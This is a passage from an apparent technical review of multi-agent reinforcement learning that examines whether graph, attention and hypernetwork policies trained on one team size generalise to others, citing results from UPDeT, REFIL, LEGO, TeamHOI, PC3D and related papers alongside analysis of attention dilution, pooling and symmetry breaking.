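| Own observation (IPPO) | 0.16 ± 0.19 | 0.12 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.14 |
| All observations (MAPPO) | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Nearby trains (LCPPO) | 0.24 ± 0.11 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |

A train's tree has the same length however many other trains there are, so changing the team size does not change the size of the input. As in MARC, the structured critic is not used during the test, so any benefit must come from its effect on the actors during training. But LCPPO was already ahead of IPPO before anything changed, and its lead in the test is smaller than the spread between results. LCPPO may simply have started with a better policy that got worse at about the same rate as IPPO's. LCPPO also rewards each train for the success of its local group, whereas IPPO rewards it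 only for its own, so the graph is not the only difference between them.

All these policies did badly in absolute terms. Even with LCPPO, fewer than one in five trains arrived after ten more joined. A classical planner with access to the whole map did better on every measure in the main experiments, with an almost perfect arrival rate. It was slower with large teams, taking 862 milliseconds per episode for 30 trains, compared with 269 for LCPPO.

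### Grid for the walls, graph for the agents

Multi-agent path finding is the more general problem of moving many agents to their goals without collisions. Learned policies for it often use both grid and graph representations. One example is MAGAT, a 2021 policy that *Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026) takes as its starting point. A convolutional network first processes a window of cells around each agent, with channels for obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. A graph network then passes messages between agents within a certain radius of each other. According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), each edge carries the agents' relative x and y positions and the Manhattan distance between them. The graph therefore keeps the information that MARC drops.

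This division suits maps with many walls. In an entity graph, a wall that fills 30 cells would need 30 nodes, unless a designer decided how to describe it as one object. A convolutional network can process the wall directly. MARC's games have almost no walls, which is part of why eight nodes are enough. *GAMBIT* (2026) uses the same combination for robots in continuous space, and trains on small teams because the interactions its graph network has to learn are local.

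Path-finding experiments do little to show whether a graph or a grid is better, because the leading designs use both. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) evaluated an improved MAGAT on 3,456 problems in warehouses, rooms and mazes, with 32 to 160 agents. Removing parts of the architecture made it perform worse. But policies that imitated an expert planner consistently beat those trained by reinforcement learning. The strongest results in this field therefore come from agents that never had to find a solution through rare rewards, the setting where MARC's advantage was greatest.

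## Can one policy handle more agents than it was trained with?

MARC's policies could not handle a fifth agent unless someone adjusted their input. Every network that reads a flat observation has this problem, because its first layer has separate weights for each input number and none for the numbers a new agent would add. If the agents share one network, the vector identifying which agent it is controlling also has no slot for the new one.

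In some games, the number of units affects the size of the network's output too. In SMAC, an agent can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack a specific enemy, so it has 9 possible actions against three marines and 13 against seven. A network with 9 outputs therefore has no output for attacking the other four marines.

The usual workaround is to pad the network with spare inputs and outputs up to a maximum team size. Training leaves the weights on the spare inputs at their random starting values, because each weight's update is proportional to its input, which is always zero. The output for "attack unit 7" also stays untrained if training never included a seventh unit to attack.

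To do without padding, a policy needs the shared encoders and pooling described earlier. The agents must also share the policy, or a fifth agent has none. And if actions name a target, the value of each one has to come from the target's own vector:

value of attacking enemy j = w · hⱼ

Here hⱼ is enemy j's vector after message passing, and all enemies share the weights w. In an invented example, the vector records whether the enemy is in range and the share of its health it has lost, and w = (2, 1). An enemy in range that has lost half its health scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A seventh enemy in range that has lost 80% scores 2.8, so the agent attacks it, although training never included a seventh enemy. Foraging does not need such outputs, because none of its six actions specifies a fruit.

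All this ensures only that the policy can run with a new number of agents, not that it will perform well. Results that papers present as generalisation may show zero-shot transfer, a better starting point for further training, or just higher scores with the numbers of agents used in training.

### UPDeT: an output for each enemy

*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) matches each attack action in StarCraft to the enemy it targets. Each agent turns every unit it observes into a vector of 32 numbers and adds one more vector that carries memory from earlier steps. Two self-attention blocks pass information among these vectors. The network then computes the values of moving, stopping and doing nothing from the agent's own vector, and the value of attacking each enemy from that enemy's vector. It discards the teammates' final vectors, since no action targets a teammate and attention has already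 passed the relevant information to the other vectors. No weight in the policy is specific to a particular unit, so the same network can control agents in battles of any size.

In two tests, attention without matched outputs did worse than the baseline, an ordinary recurrent network. One variant pooled all the vectors into one before computing the action values. In the other test, Hu, Zhu and colleagues broke the link between enemies and attack actions. A likely reason for the second result is that self-attention treats all enemy vectors alike. If the value of attacking one enemy has to come from another enemy's vector, the network cannot identify which of the other vectors describes the target.

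In training on a fixed scenario, UPDeT's clearest improvement came with four marines against five, where it raised performance by around 80% over the recurrent network. UPDeT stayed the same size as battles grew, while the recurrent network for 20 marines against 21 was almost twice as large. UPDeT gained less in a battle of 64 against 64 in another simulator, MAgent, where observation size and the number of actions do not depend on the number of agents. This fits the idea that matched outputs help most when the number of units determines the shape of the network, though the two simulators also differ in other ways.

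In the transfer tests, one team trained with three marines, then continued training in larger battles, up to seven against seven. Another team went from seven to three. UPDeT kept all its weights. The recurrent network kept only its memory cell and got new first and last layers, because the old ones no longer fitted. UPDeT then converged in at most a tenth of the steps that the recurrent network needed, and in about a hundredth of the steps needed from scratch. This is good evidence of a better start, but the comparison with the recurrent network partly reflects how much of each network was kept. Hu, Zhu and colleagues also plot the scores before any further training and describe them as strong generalisation, without giving numbers. All the battles were between equal teams of marines, where the right tactics may hardly depend on the number of units.

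Other researchers had already used networks of this kind to enlarge teams in stages. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* classes two of these efforts as curriculum methods. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) trained policies on graphs of agents and other entities, and Long and colleagues (2020) proposed the evolutionary population curriculum. Long and colleagues observed that the agents that do best in a small team do not always adapt best to a large one. Their method therefore keeps several groups of agents at each stage, combines them into larger teams, trains these further and promotes the groups that adapt best. Because the agents train again after each enlargement, such results show that training in small teams gives agents a better start in larger ones, but they do not show zero-shot transfer.

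### REFIL: reusing what small groups teach

The factorisation paper's method, REFIL, trains on several team sizes at once. It builds on the observation that an agent can often ignore most of the scene. A football attacker who has broken through the defence needs to watch only the goalkeeper, whether the match is five-a-side or eleven-a-side. The relevant entities aren't known in advance, so REFIL splits all the entities into two groups at random and trains the network to estimate values from those groups.

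In the foraging scene, a split might put agents 2 and 4 and the fruit at (5, 2) in one group and the other five entities in the second. The network makes two estimates for each agent, one from the entities in its own group and one from those outside it. The mixing network combines all eight estimates into a team value, and training pushes this value towards the same target as the value computed from the whole scene. Two level-2 agents can be near a level-4 fruit in a game with three agents or with eight, so what the network learns about this group may help in both.

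To make a split, REFIL draws a probability p evenly between 0 and 1, then puts each entity in the first group with probability p. With eight entities, this makes every group size from 0 to 8 equally likely, so the first group contains at most one entity in 2/9 of splits, or 22%. If a fair coin decided for each entity, this would happen in only 9 of 256 splits, or 3.5%. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss from the split scenes:

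L = (1 − λ) L_whole + λ L_split

A moderate λ worked best. With λ = 1 the agents learned nothing significant. This is probably because REFIL does not split scenes when agents act, so they still had to act on whole scenes.

*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used an artificial game to test whether the benefit comes from ignoring the right entities. Eight agents in a ring of six cells belong to two groups, and each agent has to end up in the same cell as the rest of its group, so the other group is irrelevant. Splitting the agents by their true groups did not significantly improve on the same attention network without splits. Random splits did better, and random splits within the true groups did best, so knowing what to ignore helped only in combination with random splits. The paper suggests that random splits help because the same small sub-scenes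 recur in many different scenes.

In StarCraft, equal teams of three to eight units fought each other, and the mix of unit types changed between battles. Over six runs per method, REFIL had higher win rates than the same attention network without splits in all three sets of scenarios. Replacing attention with mean pooling gave poor results, and max pooling was marginally worse. But the test battles came from the same range of sizes as the training battles, so the results don't show how REFIL would perform with more than eight units per team.

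### Hypernetworks and local graphs

A shared encoder applies the same weights to every entity of a type. Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, let the weights depend on the entity's features. They used a hypernetwork, which *SPECTra* (2025) defines as a network that generates the weights of another network. The input layer then computes

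z = Σⱼ W(xⱼ) xⱼ

where xⱼ holds the features of entity j and W is the hypernetwork. The sum accepts any number of entities in any order. A further hypernetwork generates output weights from each enemy's features, so every attack action gets a value of its own.

Suppose two agents are next to a fruit. With a fixed weight of 1, agents with levels 2 and 2 give the same sum as agents with levels 1 and 3. If the hypernetwork instead sets each agent's weight equal to its level, the sums become 4 + 4 = 8 and 1 + 9 = 10. In the terms of *Deep Sets*, W(x)x is one choice of φ, so the method cannot represent anything that a Deep Sets network could not, though it may make some functions easier to learn. Hao and colleagues also proposed a simpler version that picks each entity's weight matrix from a fixed collection, much as an R-GCN picks a matrix for each relation. *Mobile Cell-Free Massive MIMO with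 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies both versions to wireless networks, argues that a limited collection may contain no matrix that suits a given entity well.

Hao and colleagues' best-known result is a 100% win rate in almost all of SMAC's hard and super-hard scenarios. Their teams had trained on those same scenarios, so this result too does not test a policy with more agents. *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) credits the method with handling observations of varying length, but that is a property of the architecture and does not show how well a policy plays with a new number of agents. *SPECTra* uses a symmetrical hypernetwork for the mixing network, which agents do not need when they act.

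InforMARL (2023), which Utke and colleagues compared with MARC in continuous space, gives each agent a graph of the agents, goals and obstacles within its sensing range. A graph network with attention turns this graph into a fixed-length vector, which the actor takes as input along with the agent's own observation. Because the graph includes only nearby entities, each agent still sees about as many neighbours as in training when the team grows, provided the space grows with it.

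### What SMACv2 changed in the test

Many of these methods became known for their results on SMAC, where some teams could win by replaying a fixed schedule of actions. SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types, and gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges instead of using the same ranges for all, as SMAC did. To score well, a policy has to respond to the units it meets.

The revised benchmark still does not test changes in team size. Each scenario fixes the number of units on both sides, and the test battles come from the same distribution as the training battles. A good score shows that a policy can handle new battles like those it trained on, but not that a policy trained with five agents would work with eight.

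Mahajan and colleagues tested team composition more strictly, though also with teams fixed at ten units. In the hard version, training teams contained at most two unit types and test teams contained all three. Both sides always had the same units, so a perfect team could win nearly every battle. The standard methods won few, and they struggled even with the compositions they had trained on. Their small generalisation gaps are therefore not evidence of success, because a win rate that is already low in training cannot fall much further in testing.

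### LEGO: a four-agent policy in teams of two to eight

Newer work tests policies with numbers of agents that were absent from training. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents an architecture called LEGO. It groups the entities an agent sees by role, such as teammate or landmark, and applies self-attention within each group. It then pools each group into one vector and joins these vectors in a fixed order, so the length of the result depends on the number of roles, not the number of entities. LEGO also describes the scene in coordinates centred on the agent, with one axis along its direction of travel, and rotates the chosen action back to the original coordinates. The actor and the critic both have this structure.

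In the main test, Spread, agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. The score is the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus one point per collision. LEGO and SEGNN were both trained with four agents and four landmarks. SEGNN is a graph network that, like LEGO, accepts any number of agents and produces actions that rotate with the scene. MAPPO and PIC have flat actors, so Wang and colleagues trained them separately for each team size. Unlike MAPPO, PIC has a critic that ignores the order of the agents. The table gives average scores and standard deviations, and scores closer to zero are better.

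| Agents | LEGO, trained with four | SEGNN, trained with four | MAPPO, trained at this size | PIC, trained at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10.6 ± 2.9 | −47.9 ± 14.5 | −9.2 ± 4.1 | −9.8 ± 1.7 |
| 3 | −23.8 ± 7.4 | −148.2 ± 44.3 | −43.4 ± 12.1 | −42.7 ± 10.1 |
| 4 | −44.0 ± 19.9 | −84.3 ± 39.2 | −135.0 ± 35.4 | −130.8 ± 15.6 |
| 5 | −79.8 ± 18.5 | −282.9 ± 202.7 | −216.3 ± 43.1 | −191.4 ± 12.8 |
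| 6 | −114.6 ± 17.0 | −859.2 ± 220.7 | −378.0 ± 67.9 | −297.3 ± 18.5 |

In zero-shot transfer to three, five and six agents, LEGO did much better than policies trained with those numbers of agents, and with two it did only slightly worse. SEGNN's score, however, was ten times as bad with six agents as with four. Both networks accept any number of agents and are unaffected by their order, so these properties alone cannot explain LEGO's success.

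MAPPO and PIC are weak baselines, however, because they were already far behind LEGO with four agents. Comparing versions of LEGO trained in different ways is more informative. Wang and colleagues also trained it from scratch with six, seven and eight agents, and in another version trained it for one million steps with four agents and then four million with the larger number.

| Agents | Trained from scratch at this size | Trained with four, no further training | Trained with four, then at this size |
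|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −196.5 | −113.4 | −99.6 |
| 7 | −265.5 | −170.8 | −145.2 |
| 8 | −360.3 | −239.7 | −150.7 |

The four-agent policy beat LEGO policies trained from scratch for the larger teams, so those policies must have fallen well short of what the architecture can do. Large teams are hard to train, and a method can look good at zero-shot transfer simply because the alternative did not learn much. The last column is a better comparison, and it shows that transfer was good close to the training size but weakened as the team grew. The four-agent policy's penalty was 14% larger than in that column with six agents, 18% larger with seven and 59% larger with eight.

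The last column also shows a better start, and SEGNN did well here too. Its four-agent weights scored −833 with six agents in this experiment, but further training raised that to −186, slightly better than LEGO trained from scratch. Weights that perform badly in a zero-shot test can therefore be a good starting point for training. SEGNN was very slow to train, though. Two million steps with three agents took 18 hours, compared with just over six minutes for LEGO, so there are no further-trained SEGNN results for seven and eight agents.

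The team-size tests do not separate the effect of LEGO's graph encoders from that of its local coordinates. On the original three-agent task, a version with the graph encoders but ordinary coordinates learned poorly, while a flat network with the local coordinates beat plain MAPPO. The full method beat both of these versions. Wang and colleagues do not report how the graph-only version performed at new team sizes.

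A LEGO policy was also tested on small drones, with two pursuers chasing one evader. Thirty steps into a 100-step trial, one pursuer was disabled, and the other kept up the chase. The disabled drone stayed in place as an obstacle to the evader, so the number of entities did not change. No success rate is given for the trials.

### TeamHOI: up to sixteen carriers

In *TeamHOI* (Lionar and Lee, 2026), humanoids in a physics simulation walk to a table, spread out around it, lift it together and carry it to a target. They all use the same policy. For each humanoid, the policy takes in a set of vectors describing that humanoid's body, the table and the target, plus one vector for each teammate's position and heading. Attention lets the policy accept any number of these teammate vectors.

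Training began with one to four figures and ended with two to eight. Because rewards differ in scale between team sizes, Lionar and Lee normalised the learning signal separately for each size, which improved results. The final policy succeeded in at least 97.5% of episodes at every size from two to eight. All of these sizes appeared in training, so the scores don't show whether the policy works with larger teams, although the paper introduces it as a policy for any team size.

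The zero-shot test used groups of 12 and 16 figures, with tables larger than any in training. Success means the table comes within 3 cm of its target. Cooperative time is the share of carrying time when every figure is touching the table.

| Figures | Success | Cooperative time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (in training) | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| 12 (new) | 80.6% | 58.2% |
| 16 (new) | 74.5% | 15.1% |

The tables were new to all three teams, so the differences between the rows come from the number of figures. Success falls only moderately, but cooperation nearly disappears. Some of the drop in cooperation is expected, because 16 figures are less likely than eight to all touch the table at once. If each figure kept contact independently and as reliably as in the team of eight, cooperative time would be about 80% with 12 figures and 74% with 16. The measured values are far lower. Lionar and Lee explain that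 the edge of the table becomes crowded and the figures never learned to fit into narrow gaps.

Eight figures can usually carry these tables, so a team of 16 can succeed while some of its members contribute nothing. A task that needs every member would be a better test. Lionar and Lee ran one with team sizes seen in training by making the tables five times as heavy. Success rose from 3.5% with four figures to 81.1% with eight, so the extra figures helped up to that point. They do not report results for 12 or 16 figures with the heavy tables.

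TeamHOI's baselines give the figures no direct information about their teammates. Each figure has an assigned place at the table and senses the others only through the table's movements, so its input has the same length in any team. A baseline trained with four figures succeeded in 94.5% of episodes with four and 61.5% with eight. TeamHOI reached 97.5% with eight, but its training had included teams of eight, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the teammate vectors from that of the wider range of training sizes.

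### Changing the team without changing the input

Even a flat policy with a fixed input size can run in a team of any size if each agent sees only a fixed number of neighbours or a fixed window of the grid. Akman and Kucharski (2026) designed their experiments in *PC3D* this way. In their version of Spread, an agent observes itself, the three nearest landmarks and the three nearest teammates. They also gave agents fixed-length inputs in level-based foraging and the Multi-Robot Warehouse.

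PC3D puts the entity structure in the critic. During training, the critic encodes every agent's observation, and a few learned queries use attention to summarise the team in a fixed number of vectors. Each agent then gets its own mixture of these vectors, called its context. The actor never receives this context but learns to predict it from its own past observations, and a learned gate controls how strongly the prediction influences its actions. Akman and Kucharski hoped this would help agents pick up clues about their team and adjust to its size.

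The agents trained in teams of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in Spread; 2, 4 and 6 in foraging; and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the warehouse. Akman and Kucharski then tested them, without further training, in teams of 7 and 8 in foraging and 9 and 10 in the other two tasks. They compared PC3D with three methods that had the same kind of actor input. IPPO's critic takes one agent's observation, MAPPO's takes a padded flat vector, and PIC-MAPPO's treats the agents as a set. The table gives average returns over five runs, where higher is better. Warehouse returns rise with team size because more robots deliver more shelves.

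| Method | Spread, training sizes | Spread, larger teams | Foraging (×100), training sizes | Foraging (×100), larger teams | Warehouse, training sizes | Warehouse, larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −57.1 | −103.4 | 6.84 | 8.24 | 2.58 | 6.17 |
| MAPPO | −42.5 | −86.1 | 5.61 | 7.91 | 1.07 | 2.77 |
| PIC-MAPPO | −42.0 | −84.4 | 6.84 | 8.40 | 2.30 | 5.67 |
| PC3D | −39.9 | −79.2 | 7.91 | 8.98 | 3.58 | 7.73 |

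PC3D scored highest in every environment, both at the original team size and zero-shot in larger teams. In the larger teams, its lead over the next best method rose from 5% to 6% in Spread, but fell from 16% to 7% in foraging and from 39% to 25% in the warehouse. Its advantage in larger teams therefore came mostly from producing better policies in general. In the warehouse, results also varied between runs by more than PC3D's lead in larger teams. Without agents trained directly in teams of 9 or 10, we cannot tell how close any method came to the best possible score.

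Comparing MAPPO with PIC-MAPPO directly tests a padded critic against one that treats the agents as a set. The set critic scored higher in all six columns. The gain was small in Spread, but in the warehouse the average return doubled. IPPO did slightly better than both there, so the set critic may only have avoided a problem that the padded critic caused. Removing only the training on contexts from PC3D made no difference to larger teams in foraging and little in Spread. The warehouse return fell from 7.73 to 6.14, again within the variation between runs.

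Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) use an even simpler method in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning...*. They train four agents with separate policies, then choose one policy and copy it to every member of a new team. The agents collect objects on a 49×25 grid, and a manager can assign each agent to a region. Each agent sees a 7×7 window with one layer for obstacles, one for objects and one for all other agents together. An earlier version had a separate layer for every agent, so the network only worked for one team size. Merging these layers discards the agents' identities, but the four-agent team learned just as well without them. Each agent also receives a map of its own region and a map of the other agents' regions added together, so copies of the same policy can still behave differently.

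The table compares copies of a four-agent policy, averaged over the choice of policy, with agents trained at each size.

| Agents | Training episodes at this size | Reward, trained at this size | Reward, copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 103.1 | 116.1 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 141.5 | 131.5 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 145.6 | 140.3 |

The team size does not change in the four-agent row, so the loss of about 7% there comes from copying alone. Separately trained agents had divided their region among themselves, while the copies all roamed the whole region. With five agents the copies were only 4% behind, so changing the team size seems to have added little to the loss from copying. The 13% gain with three agents is harder to attribute to transfer, because the copied policy had trained for three times as many episodes as the policies it beat. The copies collected the same number of objects as the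 separately trained agents, and Takahagi and colleagues suggest that the copies were better at avoiding collisions.

The method achieves these results zero-shot with one agent more or fewer than in training, without entity vectors or a relational graph. Like those representations, the merged layer stays the same when agents swap places. The method suits games in which agents only move and collect whatever they walk over, but not games in which they must select a specific unit, such as unit 7.

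Takahagi and colleagues also trained the copies further. Five agents that began with the best four-agent policy needed 5,000 episodes to pass the final score of agents trained from scratch for 50,000, which the paper describes as a 90% reduction. Counting the 30,000 episodes used to train the original policy, the reduction is 30%. For three agents, the copies needed 3,000 episodes to beat a team trained from scratch for 10,000, so this saves training only if the four-agent policy already exists. For teams of six and eight, the paper maps where the copies collected objects and shows that they kept to their regions or filled in where others were missing. It gives no scores for these teams because training agents at those sizes for comparison would have required too much computation.

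## Why can a network that accepts any number of entities still fail on new numbers?

SEGNN accepts any number of agents, yet its score was ten times as bad with six as with four. *Discrete Diffusion for Complex and Congested Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) notes that permutation equivariance allows its planner to take larger teams as input but does not guarantee that it generalises to them. Failures on new numbers of entities have several causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

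### Attention spreads out

Suppose only one entity matters to an agent, and its attention score is 4 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Among n entities, its weight is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1)

Suppose softmax attention scores one relevant entity 4 points above all the others, which score equally. Among n entities, the relevant one then receives a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + n − 1), which is 0.93 for 5 entities, 0.53 for 50 and 0.22 for 200. The remaining weight is spread evenly over the irrelevant entities, so with 200 entities the agent receives mostly their average.

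Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that ordinary attention cannot avoid spreading its weight more thinly as the number of items, n, grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n. The difference has a fixed limit whenever the inputs come from a finite set, such as the levels and cells of a given grid. In the language model Gemma 2B, the difference averaged 5.7 across attention heads. With that difference, the weight on a single relevant item would fall to one half at about 300 items.

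They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. The second row shows a remedy that sharpens attention when the weights are too even.

| Items | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

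Doubling the number of items reduced performance by only 1.5 percentage points at first, so the spread of attention over more entities is unlikely to explain a collapse between four agents and eight. It is a more plausible problem when every cell is an entity, because moving from a 10×10 grid to a 30×30 one adds 800 entities. It also cannot explain why the attention agents in the object-pushing experiment got worse with fewer objects, since fewer objects make attention sharper.

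Adaptive temperature divides the scores by a smaller number when attention is spread out, which widens the gaps between them. In the extreme case, giving all the weight to the top-scoring item can reduce accuracy, because on large sets the wrong item sometimes scores highest. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s log n, where n is the number of items and s is learned. If this produces a gap of 4 among 5 entities, the gap grows to 9.7 among 50, and the relevant entity keeps a weight of 0.997. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical result that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp. But the scaling exaggerates mild preferences. An agent that gives a near fruit twice the weight of a far one among 5 entities would give it 5.4 times the weight among 50. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces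 softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, so adding irrelevant items need not change the result.

There is less evidence from teams of agents. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) penalised evenly spread attention during training. In teams with one to three extra robots, the resulting policies matched or outperformed the originals. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) found that competing transformers for StarCraft teams spread their attention almost uniformly. Sharpening it did not solve the problem, because attention also has to fall on the right entity. With strong sharpening, the network attended almost exclusively to a vector summarising the agent's past, even in battles with only three marines.

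### Sums, means and neighbourhoods change

A sum over entities grows with the team, while a mean does not reflect the team's size. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that the right choice for a task depends on what counts as a larger version of the same scene. If adding blank entities should leave the output unchanged, a sum works, provided that blanks contribute zero. If copying every entity the same number of times should leave the output unchanged, a mean or a maximum works.

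In one study, networks trained on small sets had to process larger ones. Averaging worked best for estimating a property of the points' distribution, and max-pooling worked best for finding the greatest distance of any point from the origin. In foraging, whether the agents next to a fruit can load it depends on the sum of their levels, which doubles if each agent is copied. Whether there is enough fruit for the team depends on the ratio of fruit to agents, which stays the same if every agent and fruit is copied. A network with only one kind of pooling may therefore compute one of these quantities correctly for new numbers of entities and get the other wrong.

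The entities around an agent can change too. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) uses "d-patterns" to describe what a graph network can detect. A node's 0-pattern is its own features. Its 1-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each set of features, its 2-pattern adds the neighbours' 1-patterns, and so on. A network with d layers must give the same output to nodes with the same d-pattern. A network with a few more layers can give any chosen output to each d-pattern in a finite collection. So if every large graph contains a pattern absent from training, some setting of the weights fits the training graphs perfectly but is arbitrarily wrong on the large ones.

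The theorem shows only that such bad solutions exist, so Yehudai and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They labelled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed network and trained a second network to reproduce the labels, which guaranteed that a solution that worked at every size existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, with a 30% probability of an edge between each pair. When the test graphs grew to 150 nodes with the same edge probability, the average number of neighbours roughly tripled and the errors grew. When the researchers lowered the edge probability to keep the number of neighbours constant, the network generalised much better. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 15%, which gives about as many neighbours as in training.

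A similar calculation applies to agents with limited vision. Suppose four agents stand at random on a 10×10 grid, and each sees a 5×5 window that lies fully inside it. Each agent then has 0.7 teammates in view on average. With eight agents on the same grid, the average rises to 1.7, but with 16 agents on a 20×20 grid it is only 0.9. So quadrupling the team on a larger grid can change what each agent sees less than doubling it on the original grid. Takahagi and colleagues used a 49×25 grid, where random placement would put an average of 0.12 teammates in a 7×7 window with four agents and 0.16 with five. This small difference may partly explain why adding a fifth agent with a copied policy did so little harm.

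Later theoretical work by Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, examines how much data a learner needs to generalise across sizes. It assumes that the correct rule is the same at every size and that the learner sees n examples of one size. The answer depends on how quickly the influence of interactions among elements fades as they become more complicated. If it fades only as a power of their complexity, the error at the training size shrinks as a power of n, but the worst error across all larger sizes shrinks only as a power of log n.

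For example, if sets have four elements with one feature each and the influence of interactions fades in inverse proportion to their complexity, the two errors shrink as n^(−1/5) and (log n)^(−2), ignoring constants. Cutting the first error to a quarter takes about 1,000 times as many examples, while cutting the second to a quarter requires squaring the number of examples. A learner with a million examples would therefore need about a billion for the first and a trillion for the second. This gap disappears if the influence of complicated interactions fades exponentially and fast enough. Rules with sharp thresholds, such as the one for loading a fruit, usually belong to the slow case, because smooth functions approximate a jump poorly.

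These results and the guarantees for permutation-invariant transformers in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) all concern supervised learning. Levin and colleagues' guarantee also becomes tight only as the training sets grow, so it provides little assurance for a team of four.

### The best strategy may change

Tahmasebi and Weber assume that the rule stays the same, which is true of the loading rule but often not of the best policy. Suppose every agent has level 1 and starts near the middle of a grid, with one level-2 fruit on the left and another on the right. Walking to either fruit takes four steps, and walking from one to the other takes eight. The episode lasts ten steps, and each fruit is worth half the total reward.

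| Team | All agents go to the same fruit first | Half go to each fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 agents | 0.5 | 1 |

When loading a fruit takes two agents, a team of two must stay together, while a team of four should split into pairs. If four agents reuse the two-agent strategy, they get half the reward they could have had. If two agents reuse the four-agent strategy, they wait at separate fruits and load neither. Agents can make either mistake even with perfect perception, and no amount of experience with two agents directly shows what four should do.

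Mahajan and colleagues bound these two sources of loss separately. Their bound for reusing another team's policy can be positive even when their bound for agents that misjudge their teammates' capabilities is zero.

A single policy sometimes contains more than one strategy. In Wang and colleagues' drone trials, the pursuers coordinated to block the evader, but after a failure left only one pursuer flying, it switched to chasing the evader directly, even though the number of entities had not changed.

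### Identical agents make identical choices

Suppose two identical agents stand in the same cell, with one tile to their left and one to their right. The team earns a reward only if the agents step onto different tiles. Both observe the same scene, so a shared deterministic policy sends them to the same tile. If the policy instead has each agent independently pick left with probability p, the team succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

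Communication does not help, because identical agents send identical messages. In *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) prove that when agents share a policy and communicate through a graph network, two agents with the same observation and equivalent places in the graph always get the same output.

In most grid games, agents cannot share a cell, so a policy can distinguish two agents by compass direction, because one sees its teammate to the east and the other to the west. A network that is also equivariant to rotation cannot use this difference. If two agents face each other across a doorway one cell wide, in an otherwise symmetric room, such a network makes both enter or both wait. A policy that can distinguish east from west could let the western agent go first.

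Agents can choose at random and try again if they clash, but this becomes less effective as the team grows. If n agents must each pick a different one of n tiles, uniform random choices succeed on each attempt with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 50% for two agents, 22% for three and under 4% for five.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) use random numbers more effectively in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. At every step, each agent draws a number and broadcasts it, then ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number attends to no teammates and the one with the lowest attends to them all, so the agents can take different roles. In a game equivalent to the two-tile example, this method always succeeded. Six methods without such a mechanism always failed when agents took their most likely action, and succeeded half the time when agents sampled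 their actions.

Breaking the tie did not solve the problem of new numbers of agents. When Patil and colleagues trained two agents with three available actions and then added a third agent, the team never succeeded, although random play would have succeeded 22% of the time. Two agents need only two of the three actions, so training had given them no reason to learn what a third agent should do.

The random ranks seemed to help in StarCraft, where policies trained with five units per side won 49.7% of battles with eight. They won none without the ranks, and none with ordinary random dropout. But the gain may not come from breaking ties, because units in StarCraft rarely have identical observations. The ranks also make agents in a team of five attend to anywhere from zero to four teammates, which resembles training with several team sizes. They lowered the win rate in the training battles from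 100% to 83%. In a food-collection game, where randomly placed food already gave agents different observations, the ranks made little difference.

Morris and colleagues compared two other ways to tell agents apart: unique identifiers and random noise added to the observations. In their Drone Scatter task, four drones search a featureless field for a hidden target and see only the ground below them. The drones communicated through a method called IC3Net, and each took its most likely action. Without noise or identifiers, the average distance between drones was 7.7 and the search took 13.3 steps. Noise raised the distance to 11.0 and shortened the search to 11.4 steps, while identifiers raised the distance to 14.1 and shortened the search to 10.1 steps.

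Each solution gives up some invariance. With random numbers, swapping two agents still swaps their action probabilities, but not necessarily the actions they take in a given episode. The noise also slows learning. In a predator–prey game, the success rate of another method, CommNet, fell from 88% to 48% when a quarter of the observation was random, but was 91% with identifiers.

Identifiers make the network treat the same scene differently depending on which agent has which label. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four agents and 40,320 ways to assign eight labels to eight, and a new agent may need a label that never occurred in training. The resulting conventions can also clash. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) describes a game in which two agents earn 1 for moving in the same direction and lose 1 otherwise. One team may learn to go left and another to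 go right, so an agent from each would lose 1 when paired.

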